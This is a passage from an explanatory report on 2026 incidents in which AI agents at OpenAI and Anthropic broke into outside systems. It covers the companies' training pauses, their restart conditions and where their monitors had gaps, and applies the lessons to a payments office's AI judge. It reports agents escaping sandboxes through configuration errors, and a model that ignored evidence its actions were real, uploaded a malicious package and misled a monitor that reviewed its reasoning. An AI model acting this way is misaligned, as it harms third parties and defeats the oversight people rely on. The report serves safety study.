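AI companies use a similar progression. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers, with a safety review before each stage. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring in the early stages, when it has less evidence about how the model behaves. The operator of a restarted payments agent also has limited evidence about how the agent behaves, however well it worked before the incident.

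The people who approve a restart should not be the ones waiting to get back to work. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also required teams it had moved to security work to meet exit criteria before returning to their usual projects. Setting such criteria before repairs begin makes them harder to lower later.

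### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

After agents broke into other organisations' systems, both companies stopped some of their own work, but each stopped something different. At Anthropic, the break-ins happened during evaluations in an outside company's environment, where a configuration error had left internet access open.

| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, July and August | OpenAI, September |
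|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | All use of the model that drove the break-in; research runs with risky tools; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Training of the most capable models |
| What resumed | Research runs, one type at a time; the largest run on 28 August | Evaluations, inside the company and with partners; most reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, on 1 October |
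| On what conditions | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence that the models behave as intended | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation and a set of required practices for partners | No live internet access, repairs after simulated attacks, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| What remained on hold | Some smaller experimental runs, as of 1 September | Some high-risk environments, as of 31 August | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as of 18 November |

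OpenAI's August pause was broader, since it stopped training that had no direct part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's mid-August position that its most capable models would not need a pause if staff followed the safeguards in its latest report. The companies differed partly because OpenAI's agents had broken out of an environment that was meant to be sealed, which put other work on the same infrastructure in doubt, while Anthropic's models had used an internet connection left open by accident.

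Anthropic resumed its evaluations before it had finished investigating why its models behaved as they did. On 30 July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later withdrew that view after concluding that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly to complete a task. Resuming early was defensible, because a sealed environment and a live monitor are useful whatever the cause of a model's behavior. But it meant that the conditions for restarting dealt mainly with containment, and that Anthropic was relying on these new safeguards while the fault in the agents remained.

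OpenAI's first set of conditions did not prevent another failure. About three weeks after the large training run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had used its strongest models to attack the new defences. They found weaknesses, which the company repaired before training resumed. The second set of conditions also removed live internet access from frontier training altogether, instead of only limiting it as the first had, so one wrong setting should do less harm.

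METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A payments office also lacks independent confirmation if the team that repaired the judge is the only one to test it.

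The new monitoring is an ongoing expense, and OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. A judge that reads every payment likewise costs the office money even when nothing goes wrong, and a second judge would too.

### Whether the monitors failed along with the agents

Neither company has reported a working monitor that degraded at the same time as its agents and from the same cause. OpenAI's monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on the evaluations in question. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It tested this retrospectively, after improving the monitor with knowledge of the incident, so the result probably overstates how well the monitor would have done at the time. OpenAI's separate security tools raised alerts, including the one on 27 June, but that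 alert did not lead anyone to stop the run.

The evaluation environment also lacked the usual instructions and classifiers, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Leaving them out weakened the agents' restraints, and the monitors that might have caught the result were not running there. An operator can find this kind of coverage gap by listing where each monitor runs. The gap isn't evidence that the monitors and the agents had the same weakness.

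Anthropic was in a similar position. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but reviewed most of them afterwards, using only a sample of transcripts. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment.

The closest thing to a joint failure comes from tests that Anthropic ran after the incidents. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic gave the record to new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but missed this one because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

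This is a cascade in the sense used earlier, because the agent's faulty reasoning made the monitor fail. It is a single case, and it happened in a test with monitors that had not been running during the incident. By contrast, Anthropic's new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. The classifiers that protect one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and the judge in its coding agent would have blocked two.

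The payments office can act on this result without knowing how common it is. A judge that reads the agent's explanation of why a new bank account is genuine could make the same mistake as the agent. When the office requalifies its judge, it should run the test cases twice, once with the agent's explanations and once without. If the judge catches more bad payments without the explanations, the office should stop showing them to the judge.
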